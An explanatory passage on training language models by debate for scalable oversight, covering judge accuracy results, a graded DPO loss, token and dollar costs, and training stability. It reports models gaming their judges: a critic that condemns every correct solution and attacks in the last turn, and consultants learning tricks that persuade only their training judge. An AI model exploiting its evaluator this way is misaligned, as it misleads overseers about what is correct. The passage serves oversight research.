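This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A simpler possibility is that the debaters hadn't improved enough for any effect to show. Arnesen and colleagues later trained a small open model and found a gain of 4 percentage points in judge accuracy. The final version beat the starting version 82.5% of the time, which corresponds to roughly 270 Elo points. At the same rate, the 100 Elo points at Anthropic would have added about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, or seven or eight questions out of 500. Elo ratings from separate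 experiments aren't strictly comparable, but an effect of that size would have been easy to miss.

Radhakrishnan thought the shortage of tasks and data was the biggest obstacle to larger gains, and said that more of both would greatly increase his confidence in the results. He proposed training the debaters and judge together on a range of tasks with known answers, then moving to a new task and freezing the judge while the debaters kept learning. Any further rise in accuracy on the new task would have to come from the debaters.

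## How much debate training gained over a single trained advocate in 2024

To test a question that Anthropic's 2023 experiment had left open, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters with a fixed judge, so any rise in judge accuracy had to come from the debaters. They also trained single advocates, called consultants, by the same method. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters learned to win. Averaged over training, accuracy was 9 points higher with debate than with one consultant, but about 7 of those points came from showing the judge a case for both answers, which didn't require training anyone against an opponent.

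### The questions and the judge

The questions came from the harder subset of QuALITY. The rules largely followed those of the earlier hidden-story experiments, with assigned sides and checked quotations. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Its standard version was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though half the consultants were defending a wrong answer. Because such a judge would make consultancy look worse than it has to, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier studies, with human judges' verdicts as the target. About 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. The researchers measured the judge's confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name, which was better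 calibrated than asking it for a percentage.

The judge's weights then stayed fixed, and neither it nor the debaters learned from an answer key.

The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4-Turbo was more capable in general, so the debaters' only advantage was that they could read the story.

### Learning to debate by imitation

Before training, Llama3-8B was a poor debater. In one published debate, two copies of the model argued over whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. One copy began "Ladies and gentlemen, esteemed judge", quoted nothing from the story and ran out of space mid-sentence. The other argued that the girlfriend couldn't be ready for marriage because she cared so much about punctuality.

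Arnesen and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They used 2,574 debate speeches, 564 from debates between people and 2,010 from GPT-4-Turbo debaters that picked the best of 32 attempts. They mixed in 1,716 ordinary instruction-following examples so that the model wouldn't lose its ability to follow instructions. They trained the consultants the same way, using 2,530 consultant speeches.

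The supervised model at least found the relevant evidence. In the same debate, it quoted the man rehearsing the line "Will you be provisionally mine?", but then repeated the same few sentences until it ran out of space. This model was the starting point for self-play and the baseline for measuring what self-play added.

### Branching rollouts

The next stage needed pairs of speeches for the same side of the same question, with a score for each. Arnesen and colleagues generated them with *branching rollouts*, in which a debate splits whenever one chosen debater speaks:

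1. The software chooses one side as the target. The same model plays both sides.
2. The target writes two alternative opening speeches and the opponent writes one. This makes two versions of the debate, which share the opponent's opening.
3. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches. There are now four complete debates.
4. The judge reads each debate and gives its confidence that the target's answer is correct.
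5. A second speech receives the score of the one debate that contains it. An opening speech receives the average score of the two debates that follow from it.

In an invented example, the two debates that follow opening P end with the judge 70% and 60% confident in the target's answer, and the two that follow opening Q end at 50% and 30%. Each opening's score is the average of its two debates, so P scores 65% and Q scores 40%. The four debates produce three pairs: the two openings, the two second speeches after P (70% and 60%), and the two second speeches after Q (50% and 30%).

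Each batch covered both sides of 1,252 questions, which gave 1,252 × 2 × 3 = 7,512 pairs. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so the model learns to make a better case for whichever answer it has to defend, right or wrong, and never learns which one is right.

### Turning confidence into a training target

Standard DPO needs to know only which of two speeches is better. It would treat a pair scored 65% and 40% in the same way as a pair scored 70% and 60%. Arnesen and colleagues changed the method so that the size of the gap matters too. They convert the judge's two confidences into a target preference:

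P = σ(γC₀ − γC₁)

They then compare that target with the preference implied by the model's own probabilities:

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀|x) ÷ π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) ÷ π_ref(y₁|x))])

Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = H(P, P_θ) + α × (imitation term)

The symbols mean:

- **x** is the prompt, which contains the rules, the story, the question, the assigned answer and any earlier speeches.
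- **y₀ and y₁** are the two speeches in the pair.
- **C₀ and C₁** are the judge's confidence scores for them, from the branching rollouts.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability.
- **γ** controls how strongly a gap in confidence counts as a preference. It was 7 for debaters and 10 for consultants.
- **π_θ(y|x)** is the probability that the model in training would write speech y in response to x. θ stands for its weights.
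- **π_ref(y|x)** is the same probability for a fixed reference model.
- **β** controls how strongly training holds the model close to the reference. It was 0.5.
- **H(P, P_θ)** is the cross-entropy, −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ). It is smallest when P_θ equals P.
- **α** is the weight of the imitation term, 0.005. This term encourages the model to give more probability to y_w, the higher-scoring speech.

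Arnesen and colleagues print the last part as +απ_θ(y_w). The plus sign would lower the probability of the better speech, so it is probably a typo.

For the two openings in the example, the calculation is

P = σ(7 × 0.65 − 7 × 0.40) = σ(1.75) ≈ 0.85

The model should therefore prefer P to Q with 85% probability. The two second speeches after P differ by only 10 points, so their target is σ(0.7), or about 67%. Standard DPO would set both targets at 100%.

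To reach the 85% target, the difference between the two logarithms has to be 1.75 ÷ 0.5 = 3.5. The model must raise the odds of writing P instead of Q to about 33 times what they were under the reference model, since e^3.5 ≈ 33. This change is spread over the many tokens of a speech, so the probability of each token needs to move only a little.

The graded target made a noticeable difference. In a trial with one round of training, Arnesen and colleagues compared standard DPO with three versions that used the judge's confidence. The version based on the logit of the confidence beat standard DPO in 71% of debates, and the version based on its logarithm won 67%. Both lost narrowly to the formula above, which uses the confidence itself.

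### Why this was not live reinforcement learning

Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of sampling and training. They sampled a batch of debates from the supervised model, trained on the resulting pairs, and sampled a second batch from the improved model. They pooled the two batches, 15,024 pairs in all, and trained again, starting from the supervised model. Their published results come from this final run.

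This is self-play, but it uses preference training rather than live reinforcement learning. The debates in the final run existed before it began, so the debater couldn't try a new tactic, see how an opponent responded and adapt, as it could in the multi-agent training described earlier. Guan and Hou, by contrast, trained their prover on the same kind of question with live reinforcement learning, using new debates in each of up to 100 iterations.

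The distinction limits what the result can show about cost and safety. Two batches of training gave the debaters little chance to find and exploit the judge's weaknesses. Arnesen and colleagues leave open the possibility that stronger models would learn to confuse the judge with long arguments whose errors are hard to find. Their result shows that a modest amount of training against a fixed judge can help, but they did not test what happens when two players keep adapting to each other.

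### What training changed

Arnesen and colleagues tested checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in the final run, on 433 questions.

The supervised model won an estimated 31% of its debates against the other checkpoints, and the fully trained model won 67%. When each checkpoint debated a copy of itself, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with the supervised ones.

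They report a p-value below 10⁻⁶, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in a million times. The test must use more than one verdict per question on the first and last checkpoints, probably by including verdicts on the checkpoints in between. A four-point gain is about 17 of the 433 questions, and even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none the other way, the probability of such a one-sided result would be about 1 in 65,000. Verdicts on the same question at successive checkpoints aren't independent, so unless the test allowed for this, the evidence is weaker than the p-value makes it look.

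Judge accuracy rose with debating skill on both easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues asked the supervised debater which answer it would prefer to defend, and counted a question as easy if it chose correctly, which it did 66% of the time. A gain limited to easy questions would have suggested that debate helps only when the debater already knows the answer.

The 4-point gain was in the judge's accuracy. Julian Michael, one of the researchers, acknowledges in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the experiments had not yet shown that debate makes the proposer, the model being trained, more accurate.

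### The comparison with trained consultants

The consultants learned by the same method, except that the judge scored each consultant's speeches alone, so training rewarded whatever made a single case more convincing. Arnesen and colleagues used the same consultants in all three of their comparisons. Ensembled and double consultancy differ only in how the speeches are presented to the judge.

| Method | What the judge reads | Average accuracy | Easy questions | Hard questions |
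|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the scores averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, with no replies | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The figures in the "Average accuracy" column cover all checkpoints, including the barely trained ones. Arnesen and colleagues state this only for ensembled consultancy, but weighting the easy and hard scores by 66% and 34% reproduces all four averages. The 77% for debate is therefore not the fully trained debater's score. If accuracy rose steadily by 4 points around that average, it went from about 75% to about 79%.

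**Hearing both sides** accounts for the 4-point difference between single and ensembled consultancy. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in a consultant who defends answer A and 65% confident in one who defends B. In single consultancy, the judge hears only one of them, believes whichever one it hears, and is right half the time. In ensembled consultancy, 65% confidence in B counts as 35% confidence in A, so the average confidence in A is (80 + 35) ÷ 2 = 57.5% and the judge picks A. Averaging corrects for a judge who is too trusting or too suspicious of consultants regardless of which answer they defend.

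Letting the judge compare the speeches directly adds about 3 more points, the difference between ensembled and double consultancy. The judge sees the same kind of speeches in both, but in double consultancy can compare their quotations before reaching a verdict.

**Having an opponent** adds the last 2 points. Unlike double consultants, debaters were rewarded in training for how their speeches compared with a rival's, and they can respond to each other in their speeches.

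The choice of baseline matters a lot to a developer deciding what to pay for. Debate gains 9 points over a single trained consultant, but 2 points over two consultants, which also generate speeches for both sides. The 2-point gain is the better estimate of how much training with an opponent helped, at least on average over the run.

Debate's lead over double consultancy also varied with difficulty, from 0.3 points on the easy questions to 3.7 on the hard ones. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, since debate is meant to help with hard questions. But there were only about 147 hard questions, so 3.7 points amount to five or six questions per checkpoint, and Arnesen and colleagues did not test whether the two leads differ.

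### Why the consultants became persuasive without becoming useful

The averages also don't show how accuracy changed with skill. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but not as consultants did.

The consultants did learn to persuade. The share of their answers that the judge accepted rose from 36% at the start of training to about 50% at the end (a second figure in the paper is 52%). If the judge's accuracy stayed at the 68% average throughout, its acceptance of right answers rose from 54% to 68% and its acceptance of wrong ones rose from 18% to 32%, a gain of 14 percentage points in both cases.

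Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training a single advocate may reward argumentative tricks that don't help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Confident repetition, for example, could make any answer sound more plausible. In a debate, the judge sees an unsupported assertion next to an opponent's quotation, which makes the assertion's weakness easier to notice, so the trick should earn less reward.

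The speeches changed in ways that fit this explanation. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the supervised model's. The consultant's contained 70% fewer quotes, though this change was barely statistically significant. The consultant also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first, even though the prompt asked for new material.

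In one published transcript, the question is why a character named Burnett was so keen to collect a 99th body. The supervised consultant used quotations that the software had verified. The fully trained consultant used ordinary quotation marks, without the marking that identifies verified quotations, and then gave almost the same speech again. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. If the researchers counted only marked quotations, part of the 70% fall may reflect this change of format. Either way, the fully trained consultant gave the judge less evidence to rely on.

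Some of the 4-point gain could come from debaters showing the judge more of the story rather than reasoning better about it. The judge can't read the story, so even loosely chosen quotations may help by revealing more of it. But longer quotations aren't always better evidence. In the debate about the girlfriend, the fully trained debater quoted the man's rehearsed proposal at length, including the decisive phrase "share my life with you for a while", while its opponent filled space with a passage about the man kicking an elevator door.

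The flat trend for consultants is also milder than an earlier result from Khan and colleagues, who found that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. But their judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, and in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael considers it far too easy to exploit. With a calibrated judge, stronger consultants didn't measurably change accuracy.

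### Whether the opponent matters

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a separate set of models for debates with only one speech per side, so neither side could rebut the other. The judge was as accurate as it had been with two speeches per side, which supports the earlier finding that rebuttals had little influence on it.

Judging from the transcripts, debaters of this size may have been too weak to refute each other. If so, a more capable model could benefit more from the second speech. In the debate about the girlfriend, one fully trained debater told the judge that its opponent's quotation wasn't in the story, then gave the same quotation, word for word, as the real one. A judge can learn little from replies like this.

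The one-speech experiment also provides the clearest evidence that training against an opponent helps. With one speech per side and no replies, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge. The models differ only in their training, where the debater was rewarded by a judge who also read a rival speech and the consultant by a judge who read only the consultant's speech.

At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debate and single-advocate consultancy. From the halfway point on, every debate checkpoint led to more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint. Training with a rival speech therefore seems to help, even when the debaters never answer each other, because the reward depends on how the two speeches compare.

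The last consultancy checkpoint complicates this result because it trailed the debaters by too little to be statistically significant. Judge accuracy with one-speech consultants also trended upward, though too noisily to distinguish from chance. Perhaps consultants learn the same useful habits more slowly, and a longer run would have closed the gap. Or the last checkpoint may have done unusually well by chance. Training both kinds of model for several times as long would help settle this and would show whether the debaters' gains continue.

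The finding matters for training compute because generating a rival speech takes less of it than running a full multi-agent game. If the benefit comes from judging speeches side by side, the rival might not need to reply or learn at the same pace. Arnesen and colleagues did not train a debater against speeches from a fixed opponent, so their experiment can't separate the value of having a rival from the value of having one that improves.

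### Whether the gains carry over to another judge

A debater trained on one judge's verdicts may learn what persuades that particular judge. To check for this, Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judge the same speeches without fine-tuning it. They then measured how closely the two judges agreed on which checkpoints were most persuasive by correlating the checkpoints' win rates under each judge. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of win rates rose together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

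The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some habits that worked mainly on the judge they trained with, while the debaters' improvement was more general. This supports the idea that having an opponent makes exploiting the judge less rewarding.

The comparison measures persuasiveness, not accuracy, so the two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, could agree closely about who wins and both be wrong. They come from the same company and may share weaknesses. Both are also AI models, so the result doesn't show that people would find the trained debaters more helpful.

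### What a comparison of human and AI judges adds

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* directly compares human judges with weaker AI judges, using untrained debaters. Its researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it only funded exploratory research and then gave up.

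Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, with no hidden text. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, so the researchers could count how many people the debate corrected and how many it misled. Each human participant judged only one debate or consultancy session.

Of the 92 people who answered a question again after reading a debate, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The trained consultants in the New York University experiment also increased confidence without improving accuracy.

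The human result is still fairly uncertain. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of this size. The change within the debate group is stronger evidence.

The AI judges began with much more knowledge:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
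|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o as their second judge, and here it gained nothing from debate. Their explanation is that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. An AI judge has no access to the plot of a hidden story, so almost any relevant quotation is useful. Its training data probably did include facts about supersonic aircraft, and a skilful argument for the false statement may then cancel out the benefit of an argument for the true one.

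This suggests that the 4-point gain from 2024 shouldn't be treated as typical of debate training, because it comes from a task in which the debaters can give AI judges a lot of new information.

The judge's ability also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The collapse of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fits that finding. Claude Sonnet 4's result is harder to explain this way. According to the human and AI comparison, it may have been too close to the debater in ability to benefit.

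These mixed results don't apply directly to a judge like the one Arnesen and colleagues used, because they had fine-tuned theirs on human verdicts about debates, and the AI judges in the 2026 comparison had no such training. Gains measured with an AI judge could understate how much debate would help people, since people improved where most of the models did not. They could also overstate it if the debaters had learned habits that appeal only to AI models.

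Using people as judges throughout training would avoid the second problem, but it would be slow and expensive, since each batch in the New York University experiment needed about 10,000 verdicts. Fine-tuning an AI judge on 1,611 existing transcripts was a compromise. Michael doubted that such shortcuts would be enough. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he says that current models aren't very good at judging or debating, and he expects competitive results to require a lot of human feedback and about as much investment as companies already make in ordinary training on human preferences.

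## What a training run costs in tokens, judge calls and money

At 2026 prices, a small debate training run costs a few hundred dollars, about four times as much as training the proposer alone for the same number of steps. The multiple depends heavily on how much each side writes.

### A formula for one step

Companies that rent out models for training usually charge separately for the text a model reads, the text it writes and the text it learns from. With the judge added, the cost of one training step is

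cost per step = D × (I × p_I + G × p_G + B × p_B + V × p_V)

The symbols mean:

- **D** is the number of debates in the step.
- **I** is the number of input tokens per debate, the text the debaters read before each turn.
- **G** is the number of tokens the debaters generate, including private reasoning.
- **B** is the number of trained-on tokens, the text the software processes when it updates the weights.
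- **V** is the number of verdicts per debate.
- **p_I, p_G and p_B** are prices per token, and **p_V** is the price of one verdict, including the judge's reading of the transcript.

A run costs this figure times the number of steps, so anything that slows learning makes the run more expensive. Google DeepMind, for example, trained more slowly to keep its run stable.

D is easy to underestimate because the software samples a group of debates for each question. With 64 questions and eight debates per question, D is 512.

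Input tokens add up because a debater processes the earlier turns again each time it responds. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with self-consistency in 23 small models, none of them trained to debate. In self-consistency, a model answers several times independently and the most common answer wins. Debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens on average, but used 3.4 times as many in total, including input. It took only 1.6 times as long, because models process input much faster than they generate output. The relative cost of debate therefore falls between the ratio for generated tokens and the ratio for all tokens.

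### The price of 100 steps

The most explicit estimate comes from a 2026 experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to debate problems from math competitions. It ran on Tinker, a hosted training service that charges by the token.

The longer of the two debate formats has four visible turns: the proposer's solution, a critique, the proposer's rebuttal and the critic's final response. Each side also reasons privately before its first turn, which makes six pieces of text. If each piece reaches its limit of 768 tokens, as the experimenters assumed, a debate has about 10,000 input tokens, 4,600 generated tokens and 7,700 tokens used for training.

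The last figure is larger than the number of generated tokens because the model learns from each debate twice, once as proposer and once as critic. Each time, the software processes both players' turns, with the opponent's as context.

The experimenters' rounded totals for a step of 512 debates were 5 million input tokens, 2 million generated tokens and 4 million trained-on tokens. They put the price at around $2.50 per step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. Running four versions of the experiment three times each, for twelve runs in total, would cost about $3,000.

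The estimate is roughly right but slightly low. Its rounded totals come to $2.64 per step, but less rounding gives $2.74, at which twelve runs would cost about $3,290. Some texts will stop short of the limit, though, which lowers the actual cost.

The experimenters calculated the cost of only the four-turn debate. The last two columns below are new calculations, using the same token limits and prices, for a debate that ends after one critique and for a proposer that trains without a critic.

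| Per training step | Price per million tokens | Four-turn debate | One critique | Proposer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | $0.12 | 5.1 million | 2.0 million | 0.6 million |
| Generated tokens | $0.30 | 2.4 million | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| Trained-on tokens | $0.36 | 3.9 million | 2.2 million | 0.9 million |
| Cost per step, without the judge | | $2.74 | $1.49 | $0.63 |
| Cost of 100 steps | | $274 | $149 | $63 |

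Each training step of four-turn debate costs 4.4 times as much as a step of training the proposer alone, and a step with one critique costs 2.4 times as much. Just over half the cost of four-turn debate comes from training on the tokens the models write, so training on fewer of those tokens would save more than generating them faster.

These multiples apply to short answers. Suppose the proposer reasons for 20,000 tokens before writing its solution, while the critic reads only the solution and still writes two texts of 768 tokens. At the same prices, adding the critic would raise the cost by about 10%. A critic that reasoned for as long as the proposer would roughly double the cost. The compute cost of debate on difficult tasks therefore depends mostly on how many tokens the critic needs to find an error.

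### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission from this estimate is the cost of the judge. A judge that reads the four visible turns but not the private reasoning would read about 3,300 tokens per debate. At the debaters' input price, one verdict on each of 512 debates would add only around $0.20 per step. Eight votes per debate, the number Google DeepMind used, would add about $1.60 if the judge had to reread the transcript each time, raising the price of the step by more than half. A judge that reasons before voting would cost even more.

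The estimate also excludes regular tests on held-out questions, abandoned runs and the experiments needed to find workable prompts. The first estimates were too low by a factor of eight because they left out the group size. The experimenters also say that a larger or newer model could easily raise the price tenfold, which would bring the twelve runs to around $30,000.

Even that is a small sum for a large AI company, but it is enough to limit how often a small research group can repeat its runs, which weakens the evidence from this experiment.

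### What the run bought

The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition questions. The proposer chose its own answer, and the judge, usually the weaker model Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether the solution was valid. Neither the judge nor the debaters saw the answer key during debate training.

The experimenters compared four kinds of training: the two debate formats, RLVR and consultancy. Their consultant picks its own answer and learns from the judge's verdict on it, so consultancy is equivalent to an RLAIF baseline. They expected consultancy to perform worst and RLVR to perform best.

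With the weak judge, the results followed that order. Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run, and both debate formats finished between consultancy and RLVR. The critic therefore seems to have made the weak judge's verdicts more useful for training.

The advantage disappeared with a better judge, a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the four kinds of training gave similar results. At least at the start, this judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic had little to add. Having it read solutions without a debate would cost about $0.06 per step at the listed input price, while adding the four-turn debate would cost more than $2. A developer who has access to a better judge should try it before adding debate. Debate is intended for tasks where no such judge exists, which excludes mathematics problems that a copy of the debater can mark.

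In the four-turn run with the weak judge, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps (about $125 into the run, by the experimenters' estimate), mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example by declaring that it fell short of a complete proof. Sometimes it agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge became less reliable in the same way, but more slowly.

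The experimenters blame the critic's lopsided reward and the fact that it always speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would fix the problem or just lead the critic to subtler tricks.

Proposer accuracy kept rising anyway, probably because right solutions won more often than wrong ones. The software scores each solution against the average for its group. If four of eight solutions are right, and the judge accepts right ones 20% of the time and wrong ones never, the average reward is 0.1. Right solutions then score 0.1 above that on average, and wrong ones 0.1 below. This difference is a fifth of what a perfect judge would produce, so a few chance verdicts can hide it. Training may therefore yield less information per dollar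 as the critic improves.

The comparison uses a single random seed, with one run of each kind, so luck could account for some of the differences. The experimenters say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. They hadn't yet run a static critic or tested the effect of an instruction encouraging debaters to seek the truth. They decline to claim that debate is the better method and describe the results as signs of life. That seems fair, and the run can't show whether the extra $200 or so was well spent. Finding out would take at least several seeds and a single-model run with the same budget.

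### How many judge calls the 2024 experiment needed

Arnesen and colleagues did not publish GPU hours or a price for their New York University experiment, but they described the sampling in enough detail to count the speeches and verdicts. They say one difference from Anthropic's 2023 work is that their training details are public.

For each question and side, the branching rollouts required four verdicts and nine speeches, three in the first turn and three in each of the two branches. The opponent wrote three of the speeches, and those three served only as context.

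| | One question and side | One iteration | Two iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches written | 9 | 22,536 | 45,072 |
| Judge verdicts | 4 | 10,016 | 20,032 |
| Preference pairs | 3 | 7,512 | 15,024 |

With 1,252 questions and two sides, each iteration multiplies the first column by 2,504.

100 steps of the Qwen experiment require 51,200 complete debates, about two and a half times as many as the two NYU iterations combined. The NYU method needs fewer because it reuses debates it has already collected. The NYU group also saved memory by training small add-on sets of weights, called low-rank adapters, instead of the whole model.

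The hidden story adds tokens that a mathematics problem wouldn't, because the debater needs the story, about 5,000 tokens on average, for every speech. Writing 45,072 speeches therefore means processing about 225 million tokens of story, unless the software stores the processed text and reuses it. Training involves a similar amount. Each pair contains two speeches, so one pass over the 7,512 pairs in the first iteration and one over the combined 15,024 in the second would process a story about 45,000 times.

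At the Qwen experiment's prices, reading and training on all this story text would cost a little over $100. The judge could easily cost more, even though it reads only short transcripts, if its price per token is much higher. If each transcript and its instructions came to 1,500 tokens, the 20,032 verdicts would require about 30 million input tokens, which would cost about $300 at an assumed $10 per million for a large commercial model. These figures are rough because the NYU debater was a different model from the one in the Qwen experiment.

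These counts leave out the consultants, the one-speech models and the trial of reward formulas, which all needed their own training runs. Testing required more verdicts, because the researchers measured debating skill by having every checkpoint debate every other one twice on each question. With six checkpoints and 433 questions, for example, this would take 15 × 2 × 433 = 12,990 verdicts, more than a single iteration of training used.

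### Hardware figures from cooperative debate

Better hardware figures come from research that uses "debate" in another sense. In cooperative debate, several models share their solutions, comment on one another's reasoning and revise their answers, without having to persuade a weaker judge. The reward usually depends on an answer key or the models' majority answer.

In *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models this way on mathematics. Each model proposes a solution, analyses the other's and writes an updated answer. On easier questions the models are prompted to compete, but this changes only the tone of the discussion, because one model's success doesn't require the other's failure. The software keeps the updated answer unless the answer key shows that the first was right and the update wrong. A separate reward model scores the answer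 that was kept.

Each run took 8 to 12 hours on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI training. This amounts to 64 to 96 GPU hours, or $160 to $240 at an assumed $2.50 per hour. Lin and colleagues also timed ordinary single-model reinforcement learning:

| Models | Trained together | Trained separately, total | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 8 hours | 7 hours | 14% |
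| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B | 12 hours | 9.25 hours | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B | 10 hours | 8.75 hours | 14% |

Lin and colleagues call the extra cost marginal, citing the one-hour difference in the first row. This is reasonable for a developer who wants both models, but one who wants only Llama 3.1 8B would pay for 8 hours instead of 3.75.

After interactive training, Llama's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 41.5%, compared with 38.4% after single-model training. The gain for the 7B Qwen model was about 1 point. To check whether extra sampling explained the difference, the researchers doubled the number of attempts in Llama's single-model training, which raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Doubling the attempts doesn't exactly match the sampling in the interactive method, which generates three texts per attempt, and the comparison used one seed. The result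 still suggests that interaction improved accuracy beyond the effect of extra sampling.

The choice of training algorithm can affect compute use more than the number of models does. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used DPO to train models on the majority answer after a debate, which took 0.73 to 1.68 GPU hours. A similar single-model method took 0.075 to 0.58 GPU hours, while live reinforcement learning of a single model took 2.2 to 7.7. The paper describes the debate method's compute use as comparable to that of the least demanding method, but debate took about ten times as many GPU hours at the low end of the two ranges and three times as many at the high end.

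In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a single model read two of its own conflicting solutions and answer again, with rewards based on an answer key. They call the additional computation modest and measure it in training steps. For their larger models, each ordinary step samples 2,048 answers, and the debate part adds at most 1,024 more, or 50%.

They also compared a shorter version of 125 steps with 200 steps of ordinary training. By the same count, the shorter run used at most 384,000 answers and ordinary training used 409,600, though the debate prompts are longer. When five copies of the model debated at test time, the shorter run averaged 55.8% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for ordinary training. But when the five copies voted without debating, it scored 51.8%, a point below ordinary training. With a roughly equal budget, then, debate training made the model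 a better debater but didn't improve its independent answers over ordinary training, so a developer who plans to drop the debate after training would have gained nothing from it.

*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer that a group of models agrees on as the training signal. One pass processes 8,000 debates, or about 2 million tokens, on Nvidia's older A100 chips. The researchers acknowledge that this costs more than ordinary fine-tuning of one model, but they don't report hours for comparison. Extending training from 8,000 to 10,000 steps took 25% more time and added only 0.32 percentage points of accuracy. A second round of debate and training usually added little or made the model worse.

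These projects show roughly what it costs to sample and train on several models' text, but their overheads probably understate the cost of debate for oversight. In cooperative debate, all the training can be useful afterwards because every model practises solving the problem, whereas a proposer and critic debate spends part of the budget training a critic whose output the developer discards. The developer also has to pay for the judge.

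The gains are even less transferable. Training against an answer key doesn't reward the kind of spurious criticism that misled the judge in the Qwen experiment, because arguments can't change which answer the key marks correct. Rewarding agreement among models is a weaker safeguard, since they may all make the same mistake, but it still doesn't reward one model for making another's correct answer look wrong.

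## Whether training two opponents at once stays stable

Debate for oversight is designed so that each side gains when the other does worse, a difficulty that cooperative debate avoids. Google DeepMind kept this kind of contest stable for a full training run, but had to cut the learning rate to a quarter and limit the length of the critic's replies. In the smaller experiment by Guan and Hou, neither player improved much. Judging by their figures, the players seem to have barely learned at all, rather than learned to play badly against each other.

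### Why two learners are harder to train than one

When a single model trains against a frozen judge, a solution that earns a reward of 0.8 today will earn about the same next week. If a critic is training too, that reward may drop to 0.3 once the critic learns to detect a skipped step in the solution. The proposer has then spent part of its training on rewards that no longer apply.

A changing opponent also makes progress hard to see from win rates. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a trading game and three-card Kuhn poker. One model played the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier and won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. A model that had learned nothing would also have won about half its games. Yet the trained model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 31.2% to 39.6% during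 training.

Training against an opponent that keeps changing also has benefits. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. It scored 5 points lower than the self-play model in mathematics and 3 points lower in general reasoning.

Learning can stall when one player is much stronger, because reinforcement learning needs some responses to earn more reward than others. In the same comparison, the model playing against Gemini was winning no games at step 16, so it had no successes to learn from, and the researchers saw little useful learning before step 128. A proposer would face the same problem against a critic that won every debate.

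Self-play makes the players equally able, but one role can still be easier than the other. Kenton and colleagues point out that the critic sees the solution before choosing its attack and can tailor the attack to it. The proposer has to write a solution that will survive whatever attack follows.

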